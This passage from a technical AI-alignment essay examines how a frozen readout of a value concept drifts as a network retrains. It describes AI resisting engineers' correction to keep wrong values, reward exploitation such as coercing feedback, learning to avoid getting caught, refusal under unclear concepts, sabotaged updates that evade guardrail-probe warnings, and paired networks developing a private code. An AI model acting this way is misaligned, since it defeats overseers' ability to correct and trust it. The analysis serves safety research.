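Some of that turning may be harmless to a frozen readout, because the penalty lets the activity move in dimensions that the readout ignores. However, the part of harmful prompts' activity that lay along the original directions also shrank, to 0.90 of its initial size with the penalty and 0.68 without it. A frozen readout would probably have lost about a tenth of its score in the protected model.

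A penalty can also hold the direction at a layer where the network no longer uses it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and the position in the text at which the refusal direction appears. In a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, the original direction still worked when added at the new layer, where it cut the score of one automated attack from 31 to 4. This shift may be one reason why Du, Fan and colleagues did better by penalising every layer. On Llama 2, 29 per cent of attacks succeeded with a penalty on every layer, compared with 48 per cent with a penalty on the last layer alone.

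### New encoders that must fit old stored vectors

Search engines have had a practical version of the frozen-pointer problem for years. An image-search system converts every picture in its collection into an activation vector, called an embedding, and stores it. It converts each query into a vector too, and returns the stored pictures whose vectors match it best. The match is commonly a cosine between normalised vectors, in which case each picture's score is *w · h*, where *w* is the stored vector and *h* is the query, and each stored vector is a frozen readout. When engineers train a better network, its queries no longer fit the old vectors, so they have to process the whole collection again, which can mean billions of pictures.

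Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, instead trained new networks to produce vectors compatible with the old ones. To pass their test, searching the old collection with the new network's queries had to give better results than using the old network's queries.

The first attempt was feature distillation, which pulled the new embedding of every old training image towards its old embedding. It failed the test. The penalty covered only the old training images, while the new network also trained on other images, and the new embeddings didn't converge to the old ones.

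What worked was a loss that kept the old classifier, the layer that had turned the old embeddings into identities:

*L = L(w_new, h) + λL(w_old, h)*

The network learns to sort faces correctly with both a new classifier and the old one, whose weights *w_old* stay fixed. Trained on about 1.7 million images of 59,000 celebrities, the new networks passed the test with little loss of accuracy. Shen and colleagues also found that a chain of networks, each trained to fit its predecessor, could stay compatible.

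For a value pointer, this would mean training the world-model so that the frozen pointer keeps giving the right answers on labelled clips. The training target is the right answer, rather than the old score as in the direction penalty, so the network may correct mistakes in the old scores if the labels are right. But the pointer's weights then become part of the training objective, and the network may just memorise the clips.

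Bui, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* that forcing a network to reproduce poor old embeddings holds back its learning. Their method lets embeddings move further from the old ones where the old network was uncertain, as it was for images of classes it had never seen. They report a 21.4 per cent improvement over the strongest conventional method in how often the best match is correct when new queries search old vectors. The same rule applied to flourishing would hold familiar cases firmly and unfamiliar ones loosely, which suits a search engine better than an agent that plans for unfamiliar situations.

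Other systems leave the new network unchanged and train a separate function to translate its embeddings. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching (2025)* describes one in commercial use, a linear function that turns each new embedding into an approximation of the previous version's. Downstream models can use the approximation without retraining, and tests with live users found no loss in quality. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, trains a small adapter for the same purpose in one to two hours on eight graphics processors, using 558,000 paired examples. Training the adapter only to match the old embeddings can lose the new network's improvements, so Byun adds penalties for changing the distances and angles between embeddings in the new space.

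These translators are alignment maps, fitted from the new space back to the old one. They don't impair new learning because they don't constrain the network, but they also don't hold the concept in place. They keep the old collection's limits too. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing an old index only defers the work of encoding everything again.

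## What should happen when the concept itself changes?

Re-location, alignment maps, frozen copies and consistency penalties all depend on the retrained network still having something the value should attach to. But the network may learn that what it treated as one thing is really two, or that nothing in the world matches its old concept.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features that somebody built a goal on break down as the model of the world changes. His examples come mostly from physics, where some concepts survived a new theory better than others.

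| What learning does to a concept | Example | What remains to decide if the concept carried a value |
|---|---|---|
| Refines it | Energy, before and after relativity | Very little |
| Splits it | Temperature becomes both a quantity in physics and a sensation of warmth | Which descendant gets the value, or how to divide it |
| Dissolves it | Air and fire as basic elements of matter | Whether anything should inherit the value |

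Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree on what counts as air. Armstrong asks whether they would still agree on another planet. An everyday concept can still work in familiar places after the theory behind it has collapsed, so a pointer to it may pass every test until the system goes somewhere new.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the problem is several problems, each needing its own solution. A model can become more detailed, as when physicists found smaller particles inside atoms. The context can change while the level of detail stays the same, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. A goal can also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, like an instruction to find a man's sister when he has no sister.

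People go through such changes too. Pärnpuu gives the example of a Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor and finds a new justification for doing so. The writer Wei Dai, whom Byrnes quotes, doubts that losing one's faith is much of a crisis in this sense, because a world of people and matter is quite similar to a world of people, matter and God. Replacing people with microscopic particles in one's picture of the world would be a much larger change.

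### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early mathematical treatment of this problem. It uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of the world, including the states the world can be in. Programmers define the agent's goal by giving each state a utility, a number for how good it is. When the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old utilities no longer apply.

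Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

He works with models that have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. De Blanc looks for a map *φ* that gives, for every state *s* in the new model, a probability for each state *t* in the old one. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

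*U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U_old(t)*

To find *φ*, he also fits a second map, *ψ*, from the old model to the new one. If *T* holds a model's probabilities of moving between states after a given action, and *A* holds its probabilities for observations, the maps should make these approximations as good as possible:

*T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ*  *A_new ≈ A_old φ*
*T_old ≈ φ T_new ψ*  *A_old ≈ A_new ψ*

The first line means that the agent can predict in the new model by translating its state into the old one, predicting there and translating the result back. De Blanc measures the errors with the KL divergence and searches for the maps that minimize their total.

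De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. His program searched from ten random starting points, and this is the best map it found, with the utilities that map implies for two goals. The first goal is his, and the second is added here to show what the same map does with a different goal.

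| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, as expected, but the result for the other goal is odd. Suppose the agent wanted the third square because its charger was there. In the old corridor that square was both third from the left and second from the right, but in the new one these are different squares. The map gives full utility to the second from the right and only half to the third from the left. If the charger is still on the third square from the left, the agent goes to the wrong place.

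The half utility is strange too. An agent that assigns 0.496 to the middle square treats standing there like a coin toss between the right square and the wrong one, even though it knows exactly where it is and the uncertainty is about what the programmers meant. Suppose the old second square had been worth 1 and the old third square −1, because the third had a dangerous hole in the floor. The new middle square would get 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007, about the same as an ordinary safe square, although nobody had checked it for a hole.

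De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. The old goal contains the least information about the states that learning has added.

By design, the method also ignores the programmers' labels for the states and uses only how the states behave. If a new model contained real people and simulated people who produced the same observations and responded identically to the agent's actions, the fit would have no basis for assigning them different values.

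De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. A layer of 4,096 units that can each only be on or off has more than 10^1,200 possible states. An alignment map is a related method that needs far less computation, because it compares activity on a sample of inputs instead of the behaviour of every state. Both methods always produce an answer, which is convenient but dangerous. De Blanc's search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change could improve. An agent that stopped at a poor one would still have a complete set of utilities and no sign that they were wrong.

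### An agent that wants diamonds

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website Arbital, uses an example that seems to avoid the vagueness of human values. Programmers want an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is crisply defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so they build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. In its model, carbon is an object of type 6, and the agent's utility is the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. The agent can easily calculate its utility by counting the diamonds in any future it imagines.

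Then it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. This agent can't consider a universe in which atoms have parts, so it can't conclude, as people would expect, that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and then carry on making diamonds. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer somewhere, built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and Arbital says it isn't obvious what it would do. It still pursues exactly its original goal, but it no longer cares about the diamonds in our world.

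Byrnes's world-model could learn quantum physics, so it would not need to invent the giant computer, but the value would be at risk. If the network came to represent "carbon atom" as an arrangement of other patterns instead of a single one, a pointer that had read the old pattern would have nothing definite to read. Arbital predicts that this problem would start long before the agent finds new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

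Redefining carbon as any nucleus with six protons decides questions that did not come up under the old goal, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who values "people" and then learns that minds are made of parts finds that chimpanzees have some of those parts but lack others, such as complex language. No further fact about chimpanzee brains settles how much to care about them.

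The agent could ask its programmers. But it might also define a programmer in terms of indivisible atoms, in which case it would have the same difficulty finding them.

A commenter on the page thinks the toy example creates much of the problem, because nobody sensible would write a model of the world by hand and specify which objects in it are diamonds. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same process to work out what one is under a new theory of physics, and its beliefs would probably adjust by themselves. The commenter still agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

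This is a good argument for learned concepts, which Byrnes's design has. The world-model's concept of flourishing would adjust to new discoveries, but the frozen readout would not. Continuing to train the readout would let it adjust, but someone would have to specify the right answers.

### Keep updating the values, or stop?

Byrnes (2026) makes this choice the centre of what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. His version takes only a few lines. With the steps separated, it runs as follows:

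1. Some source of labels marks things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and these labels shape what the system wants.
2. The labels match what their makers intended in familiar situations, but not in every possible situation.
3. A capable system will eventually reach unfamiliar situations, for example by inventing new technology.
4. If the labels keep updating the system, its desires come to fit the labels even where the labels are wrong, and the system pursues those desires.
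5. The system has to keep learning about the world, since continual learning is central to how it works.
6. This learning changes the concepts to which the earlier labels attached value.
7. If the labels stop updating the system, nothing adjusts its old desires to the changed concepts, so they stop meaning what they used to.

Whether engineers keep updating or stop updating the concept a value is attached to, the system ends up with a value that nobody intended. Those who re-locate a pointer every year with fresh labels have chosen to keep updating, while those who rely on a frozen copy, an alignment map or the original anchor clips have chosen to stop. The argument shows only that both choices eventually fail, not how quickly, so one of them might fail slowly enough to be tolerable.

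Byrnes had described the two sides at greater length a year earlier in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where "sculpting" means letting reward reshape what the system wants. A system sculpted too much fits its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. He doubts that the usual remedies for overfitting would help, because the intended desire may not be the simpler one. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately affects the other person's behaviour.

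A system shaped too little has desires that depend on the accidents of its early training, so they are hard to predict. Byrnes considers this a minor danger compared with the instability of the concepts themselves. Suppose the system values flourishing and thinks of a plan that fits some of the concept's associations very well and others badly. A person would think it over and check how each aspect felt. Byrnes isn't sure what the system would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts to replace the confused one, and these would start with no value attached, leaving the system indifferent to the people concerned.

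He thinks people underestimate this risk because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own sense of right and wrong, so the concept seems to extend well to any case. A system without human social and moral instincts has only the pattern it learned.

Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they can discuss whether a science-fiction scenario would be good for people. Byrnes replies that their training data are full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios aren't really new to them. One commenter on the essay disagrees more deeply, arguing that people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning, and that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, whatever their instincts. If so, a world-model that learns from culture might already contain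 much of what Byrnes thinks is missing.

Byrnes describes something between constant updating and none. In his account of human compassion, the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch, and updates that recogniser only when a person is present. When people are absent, it still responds to thoughts about them but stops learning. He suggests this is why most people do not gradually learn to cheat friends who are out of sight. Similarly, engineers could let labels update the pointer only in situations that the engineers could judge well. In 2026 Byrnes withdrew part of the claim he had built on this example. He now says that pausing updates doesn't by itself make a system kind, and that what matters is pointing the reward at the right thing.

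In his 2026 notes, he tentatively prefers continued updating, if he has to choose. He also considers whether to lock in values such as the wrongness of torture. If they are left unlocked, nobody can predict what the system will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but if they are locked, the system cannot grow morally and may break under those same changes. Here too he leans towards leaving the values unlocked.

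One of his reasons is that human societies already live this way, and would face both dilemmas even if nobody could ever build AGI. He had kept rejecting each approach because of one side of a dilemma, then its replacement because of the other, and came to think he had to accept one of them. He also hopes that an AGI could help with the problem early, before it or anyone else had deployed much new technology. He thinks this would postpone only some of the changes, because careful philosophical thought alone can overturn a system's concepts.

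This preference counts against valuing a frozen concept of human flourishing, because freezing the concept stops the updates. But the fact that human societies allow such updates is weak reassurance for a system much more capable than people, since the problem in premise 4 gets worse as the system gets better at finding where labels fail.

### Looking for the concept's successors

Armstrong thinks a system should extend its goals as its model changes, which he calls concept extrapolation. He wants the system to first work out several things the old goal could now mean, then choose among them or combine them.

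In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the word and the face always match, the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Then it gains the ability to change the text and sees that a sad face can have "happy" written on it. It should now notice that its reward could have been about the words or about the faces, and keep both possibilities.

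Unlabelled data can show which of the features a label might refer to need to be distinguished. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. A pair of zeros is labelled "zero" and a pair of ones is labelled "one". People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would sort the images correctly. If the system then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it instead sees images in which the left and right halves disagree, it learns to treat those halves as separate features.

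For flourishing, scenes like the smiling hostage and the tired but proud nurse would serve the same purpose as the mismatched digits. The system wouldn't need labels for these scenes to learn that looking happy and living well don't always go together, but it would still need some way to decide which of the two the value should attach to.

Armstrong treats asking humans at that point as a stopgap for today's weak systems, and says people wrongly assume it is his plan. He thinks getting the right meaning onto the list at all is a bigger challenge. If an AI were deciding between videos of happy people and actual happy people, he would consider the problem mostly solved.

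One way to proceed without choosing is to give every candidate diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose that a system has 10 units of resources and gives *x* to the happiness of real people and 10 − *x* to videos of happy people. It then maximises

*ln x + ln(10 − x)*

which is largest at *x* = 5. Half of the resources go on worthless videos, but real people still get half, and a plan that left them nothing would score minus infinity. Armstrong calls this kind of combination a placeholder for a better method.

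Filan's main objection is that the number of candidates has no limit. Some quantity is always reaching a new level, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain (the digital currency's transaction record). "Value flourishing" and "value flourishing until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then value its opposite" fit all past evidence equally well if the blockchain has not yet reached that length. Diminishing returns cannot reconcile two opposite candidates, and a plain average of *v* and −*v* is 0, which would leave the system indifferent.

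Armstrong answers that odd candidates cancel out. For each one that halves a value for no reason, another increases it by half, so the average doesn't change. But this works only if the system gives both the same weight, so a candidate that turns *v* into −*v* needs an equally plausible partner that turns it into 3*v*. Filan points out that this amounts to a prior, a starting judgement about which extensions are likely. Armstrong would base it on simplicity and on what people say about how their values should behave. For example, few people would agree that their concern for others should reverse when a blockchain gets longer.

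That is reasonable for the blockchain, because everyone agrees it is irrelevant. It is harder when people disagree about what is relevant, as with the brain-computer hybrids that Byrnes mentions. Armstrong cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral concept. People judge it a success by the values they reached by following that path, and he accepts that a standard for extending concepts well has to be extended too. He says no theory shows the approach must work or must fail, and he expects to learn more from experiments than from theory.

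### Rejecting plans when the concept is unclear

A system could also refuse to act wherever its concepts break down. In one approach Byrnes has considered for his design, whenever a monitor flags that the system is thinking about an unclear case, the thought's valence is forced negative, so the system drops the plan. This requires a monitor that can recognise such cases, which is a separate problem.

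Refusing to act is attractive because no one has to know what the old concept should now mean, but it works only if doing nothing is safe. Byrnes notes that it would be a bad rule for a system flying a burning aeroplane, but some indecision would be acceptable in most early uses of AGI, such as designing new technology.

However, a useful system would often have to refuse. If each step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of involving an unclear case, independently of the others, a 50-step plan has a 92 per cent chance of involving at least one. The plans people most want from an advanced system are long and have unfamiliar consequences. Each discovery that splits a concept also adds new unclear cases, so a system that had learned for ten years would probably refuse more than it did in its first year.

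Byrnes expects that programmers whose system was paralysed by caution would make it less cautious until it did something useful, and he sees no reason to believe that the remaining caution would be enough. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he also worries that a careful system would have to compete with rogue AGIs that had no such restraint.

The system might ask for help instead of refusing. A simple program could pause it and print its internal activity for people to judge, but they would need much better tools for reading that activity than he expects to exist. If the system itself wanted to ask, it could explain the case far better. But "ask my supervisor when I'm unsure" would then be another learned concept with its own unclear cases, such as a supervisor who is drunk or dead, or a question phrased to get a particular answer.

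### Leaving it to the system

Some researchers expect a capable agent to solve the problem itself, because an agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to make sure it still cares about them after it learns nuclear physics. Byrnes relies on this in his 2026 notes when he says people can trust an AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) gives the most detailed account of how a value might stay attached to a concept as an agent learns. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and his story would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, as long as it made diamonds. The agent first learns to predict a lot of data, which gives it a concept of diamond. It then imitates people approaching diamonds, and training rewards it for getting near them. Turner hopes that this makes the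 agent lastingly motivated by the concept, and that it eventually becomes reflective enough to manage changes in its own values.

In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that such training would produce a mixture of goals. The agent might care about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds, rather than about diamonds existing. Turner asks why the agent wouldn't care about these things in addition to diamonds existing, but he agrees that the right motivation might not form properly and calls this a main way his story could go wrong. He thinks fairly simple measures could plausibly prevent it.

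The disagreement matters because an agent that preserves its values will preserve them even if they are wrong. If it valued glitter, it would try to keep valuing glitter each time it revised its understanding of physics, and it would resist engineers who tried to correct it. With a value as hard to specify as flourishing, a small error at the start would become permanent.

Drift is an unplanned side effect of learning, so the agent would also have to monitor its own pointer and recognise the concept after the change, which is the same problem the engineers face. It would have better access to its own activity than they do, and it would know the new physics. But it would also have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, or whether brain-computer hybrids can flourish, and wanting to keep a value doesn't ensure that it would decide such cases as people would.

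### Concepts that must carry over

The remaining hope is that any good model of the world will contain certain concepts, which would make the problem rarer than the diamond example suggests. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls these concepts natural abstractions. Each summarises information available in many different places. For example, a light reading taken almost anywhere outdoors in a city shows whether it is daytime.

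Wentworth and David Lorell have turned the idea into mathematics. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two observations, such as light readings at opposite ends of the city. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.
- Mediation: for someone who already knows the variable, *X₁* gives no further information about *X₂*.

Suppose an old model has a variable *R* that meets the redundancy condition, so *R = f(X₁) = g(X₂)*. A new model predicts the same observations but explains them with a different variable, *M*, which meets the mediation condition. Once *M* is fixed, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, so *f(X₁)* and *g(X₂)* are too. Both equal *R*, so with *M* fixed, *R* is independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. Each value of *M* therefore determines the value of *R*, so the old concept is a function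 of the new one.

Anyone who knows the new model's variable *M* could in principle calculate *R*, however strange the model is. For example, two nearby readings may agree because of the weather as well as the time of day, so a new model would need an *M* that includes clouds. That *M* would still determine whether it was day.

Diamond may come close to meeting the redundancy condition. Its hardness, its density and the way it bends light each distinguish it from most other materials, and a theory that explains why these properties occur together must in effect distinguish diamond, however it describes atoms. The argument guarantees that the old concept can be recovered, but it puts no limit on how hard the calculation is, and the function needed may be far from the linear one that an alignment map fits.

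Flourishing looks much less promising. A person's face doesn't determine whether they are flourishing, as the hostage example shows, and neither do their medical records, income or friends' reports. Each gives only partial evidence, so the redundancy condition fails and the proof doesn't apply. Some narrower part of the concept, such as being alive, might meet the condition.

The proof also needs the old and new models to agree about the observations, and an agent's own plans can break that agreement. Byrnes thinks discussions of natural abstractions overlook this. Deciding whether a new technology is good means judging the world after people deploy it, and that world might have different natural abstractions from ours. He would like a concept that stays precise in every future the system could bring about, that the system could safely pursue single-mindedly, and that would help protect people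 against other AGIs. He knows of none, but he doesn't think the search is obviously doomed.

Wentworth expects that people could learn even unfamiliar concepts, much as someone who grew up in a desert could learn what snow is. That may well be right, and it would help engineers understand what the system was thinking about. But after learning what a brain-computer hybrid is, a person still has to work out what it would mean for one to flourish.

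## How would anyone notice that the pointer had drifted?

Engineers can notice silent pointer drift only by comparing the pointer's scores with something else, and the choice of comparison determines which errors they can find.

### Labelled examples kept only for checking

The most direct check uses labelled examples that engineers never use for refitting. After each round of training, they run these examples through the network, score them with the current pointer and compare the scores with the labels. They can't use the anchor examples for this, because a readout with thousands of weights can fit all of them and still be wrong on other inputs. A separate set can reveal both a moved representation and a changed concept, but only if it includes some of the cases the pointer gets wrong.

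If the pointer is wrong on a share *p* of the relevant cases, and engineers check *n* of them at random, the chance that they see no error is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share the pointer gets wrong | Chance that 200 checks miss every error | Chance that 300 checks miss every error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.134 | 0.049 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.819 | 0.741 | 2,995 |
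| 1 in 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes perfect labels. If the labellers are wrong in 2 per cent of cases, 300 checks will produce about 6 disagreements with a perfect pointer and about 9 with one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Chance makes the count vary by 2 or 3, so engineers could hardly tell the two pointers apart.

Reusing the examples also weakens the check. Two rounds with 200 fresh examples each would miss a 1 per cent error with a probability of 0.018, but a second round with the same 200 adds nothing if the error hasn't changed. If engineers keep refitting until a readout passes, they will eventually accept a bad one. If they try 20 readouts, each wrong on a different 1 per cent of cases, the chance that at least one passes all 200 checks is about 0.94.

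More importantly, the formula covers only the kinds of case that engineers sample. Suppose that 10 per cent of the situations the system will face did not exist when people labelled the examples, and that the pointer is wrong on a tenth of those and right on everything else. Its overall error rate is 1 per cent, but 300 checks on old situations would find no errors. With 30 checks on new situations, the chance of finding none would be only 4.2 per cent. To run those checks, engineers would have to recognise which situations are new and judge them correctly.

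An agent looks for the plans that score highest, so it may choose an overrated plan that random checks miss. Suppose the pointer badly overrates one plan in 1,000. Then 300 random checks will probably find nothing wrong, but an agent that compares 1,000 plans has a 63 per cent chance of considering at least one overrated plan. It will choose that plan if the mistake raises its score above those of the sound plans. Engineers should therefore also check the plans that the pointer rates highest.

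### Watching the scores without new labels

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared several checks that need no new labels. They fitted probes for harmful requests, set each cutoff to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and then replaced the language model with a later public version. The flagged share of harmless prompts at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from 1 to 15 per cent. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, so this is another case in which the cutoff failed even though the probes ranked prompts about as well as before.

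One of their checks stores the harmless prompts that set the cutoff and scores them again on the new model. It estimates the share above the cutoff *T* from the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the new scores:

*share above the cutoff ≈ 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)*

where *Φ(z)* is the share of the normal curve below *z*. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 2.33, the share is 1 per cent. If the new model raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the share becomes 6.4 per cent. The check raises an alarm when the estimate at least doubles or halves.

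Shire and Kim tried the checks on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer. They counted a probe as damaged if its real false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, which happened in about two-thirds of the combinations.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated share above the cutoff | 92% | 90% |
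| Direct count of stored prompts above the cutoff | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any difference between old and new scores | 97% | 54% |

This kind of check misses any change that does not affect the overall distribution of scores. When the real people and the game characters swapped places in the toy network, the mean and spread of all the scores stayed the same, so a reference set that mixed the two groups would not have triggered an alarm. A set of only game characters would have shown their average score jump from 0 to 2. Engineers therefore need a separate reference set for each kind of case they worry about, and someone has to sort the cases into those sets.

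Shire and Kim also tested deliberate sabotage. They trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harm while keeping the model otherwise close to a normal update. In three of five training runs, detection for one of the three targeted categories fell by at least 10 percentage points without triggering a warning from either the AUC rule or the estimated share. Checking against a reserve of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three cases. But Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and it protects only the categories that somebody thought to include.

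It is hard to keep such a reserve out of the network's training data. Shire and Kim removed every training example whose prompt matched one of their evaluation items, but one set of conversations still contained 763 of the items in other turns by the 400th training step. A system that learns from whatever it encounters could easily encounter the test items too.

### Several readouts and an alarm

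Engineers could fit several readouts for flourishing, each to different evidence, such as labelled videos, written accounts of people's lives, and health records from years later. A program would raise an alarm whenever the readouts disagreed. Comparing them needs no labels while the system is running, so the program could do it for every plan the system considers, including plans for new situations.

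If two readouts each give the wrong verdict on 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 2 per cent of cases. A sample of 300 unlabelled cases will then almost certainly include a disagreement, and both readouts are wrong on the same case only once in 10,000 cases. If nine in ten of each readout's errors instead have a common cause, the readouts disagree on only 0.2 per cent of cases, and a sample of 300 will more likely than not include no disagreement. Both are wrong on 0.9 per cent of cases, and comparing them on more cases will not reveal those errors.

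| What the second readout reads | Its labels | What a disagreement can reveal | What both readouts get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same layer | The same clips | Differences in fitting | Movement of the layer, and misleading cues in the clips |
| Another layer | The same clips | Movement of one layer | Misleading cues in the clips |
| The same layer | New evidence | A misleading cue in one set of labels | Movement of the layer |
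| A frozen copy of the old network | New evidence | Movement of the layer, or a misleading cue in one set | Cases that the copy can't represent and the new labellers misjudge |

Shire and Kim's results illustrate the first row. They replaced their weighted-sum probe with a small neural network that read the same layer. This gave almost no protection, because the activity that both probes read had shifted. Over nine comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight for the original probe and in seven for the small network, and the two probes' changes were always within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Duan found that, of the probes that deteriorated badly under LoRA fine-tuning or under LoRA fine-tuning with the model's weights stored in fewer bits, about three-quarters did so under both.

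Training can even produce agreement. Dingeto studied pairs of networks in which one describes a model's activity in words and the other reconstructs the activity from the description. Engineers treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the description is true. In all five runs with standard training on made-up stories whose facts were known, the pair developed a private code in which the second network relied on false statements. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with the first network, the share of these false statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from between 53 and 89 per cent to between 8 and 23 per cent, while it still depended on true statements. Readouts of flourishing that were trained to agree might likewise agree about something other than flourishing.

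### Changing the activity and watching the predictions

Engineers can also steer the network along the concept direction, or remove the activity along it, and check whether its predictions and plans change as they should. In the scene of the hostage smiling for his captors, strengthening a direction that represents flourishing should make the network predict that he will soon be free and well. If the direction represents looking happy, the network should only predict a wider smile. Engineers can compare these changes with the effects of equally large pushes in random directions, since any large push changes the network's output in some way.

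Unlike a test on labelled examples, this can reveal a pointer that reads information the network no longer uses. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's study, the model's accuracy at recalling tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while a refitted probe showed no clear trend. An engineer who looked only at the probe would have had no reason to investigate, although the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that the information stayed the same.

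An intervention can also suggest drift where there is none, or miss drift that has happened. If the network has a second route to the same answer, removing the activity the pointer reads changes little even though the pointer is correct. Pushing the activity along the direction that detects the concept can also have little effect, because that direction is often a poor one for changing the network's behavior. Drift can go unnoticed if the network has merged game characters and real people into one concept. Strengthening that concept in scenes of real people still gives sensible predictions, so the pointer passes the test unless engineers also try it on game characters.

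### Measuring how far the network has moved

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes tools for monitoring a language model during training, which add about 9 per cent to the computation. Every 25 to 50 steps, a program runs a fixed batch of neutral text through the model and measures the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of a reference model. At each checkpoint, the program also measures how far and in which direction each layer's activations have moved from the base model's.

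These numbers detect that something has changed, but Verma warns that a higher divergence means only "more changed". Two of Verma's training runs remained stable but reached different validation accuracies, 0.555 and 0.650. The direction in which their activity had moved separated them better than how far it had moved. None of the seven instruments in Verma's toolkit scores examples of a chosen concept. Like the LwF penalty, the output divergence stays at 0 if later layers compensate for a rotation. The activity measure detects the rotation, but it also detects movements that don't affect the pointer.

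Linear CKA, a common similarity score for whole representations, ignores shifts and rotations, as Laakso and Cottrell's correlation does, so it misses the movements most likely to make a fixed cutoff unreliable. When Shire and Kim compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, linear CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer they tested, while the false alarm rate at the probe's selected layer roughly tripled. Measures of distance are useful mainly for deciding when to run a direct check of the concept.

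### Byrnes's four signs of an unclear case

Byrnes suggests four signs by which a simple monitor might recognise that a system's preferences have met a case they do not cover.

The first is wide uncertainty. Each assessor would output a range of possible scores, and a wide range would mean that it had no clear verdict. However, a drifted readout can be confidently wrong. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) added artificial drift to the activation vectors that safety classifiers read. At the largest drift, only 36 per cent of high-confidence predictions were correct. A confidence-based check did better in Shire and Kim's study. It raised fewer false alarms than the estimated share did, but it flagged only 48 per cent of the damaged probes.

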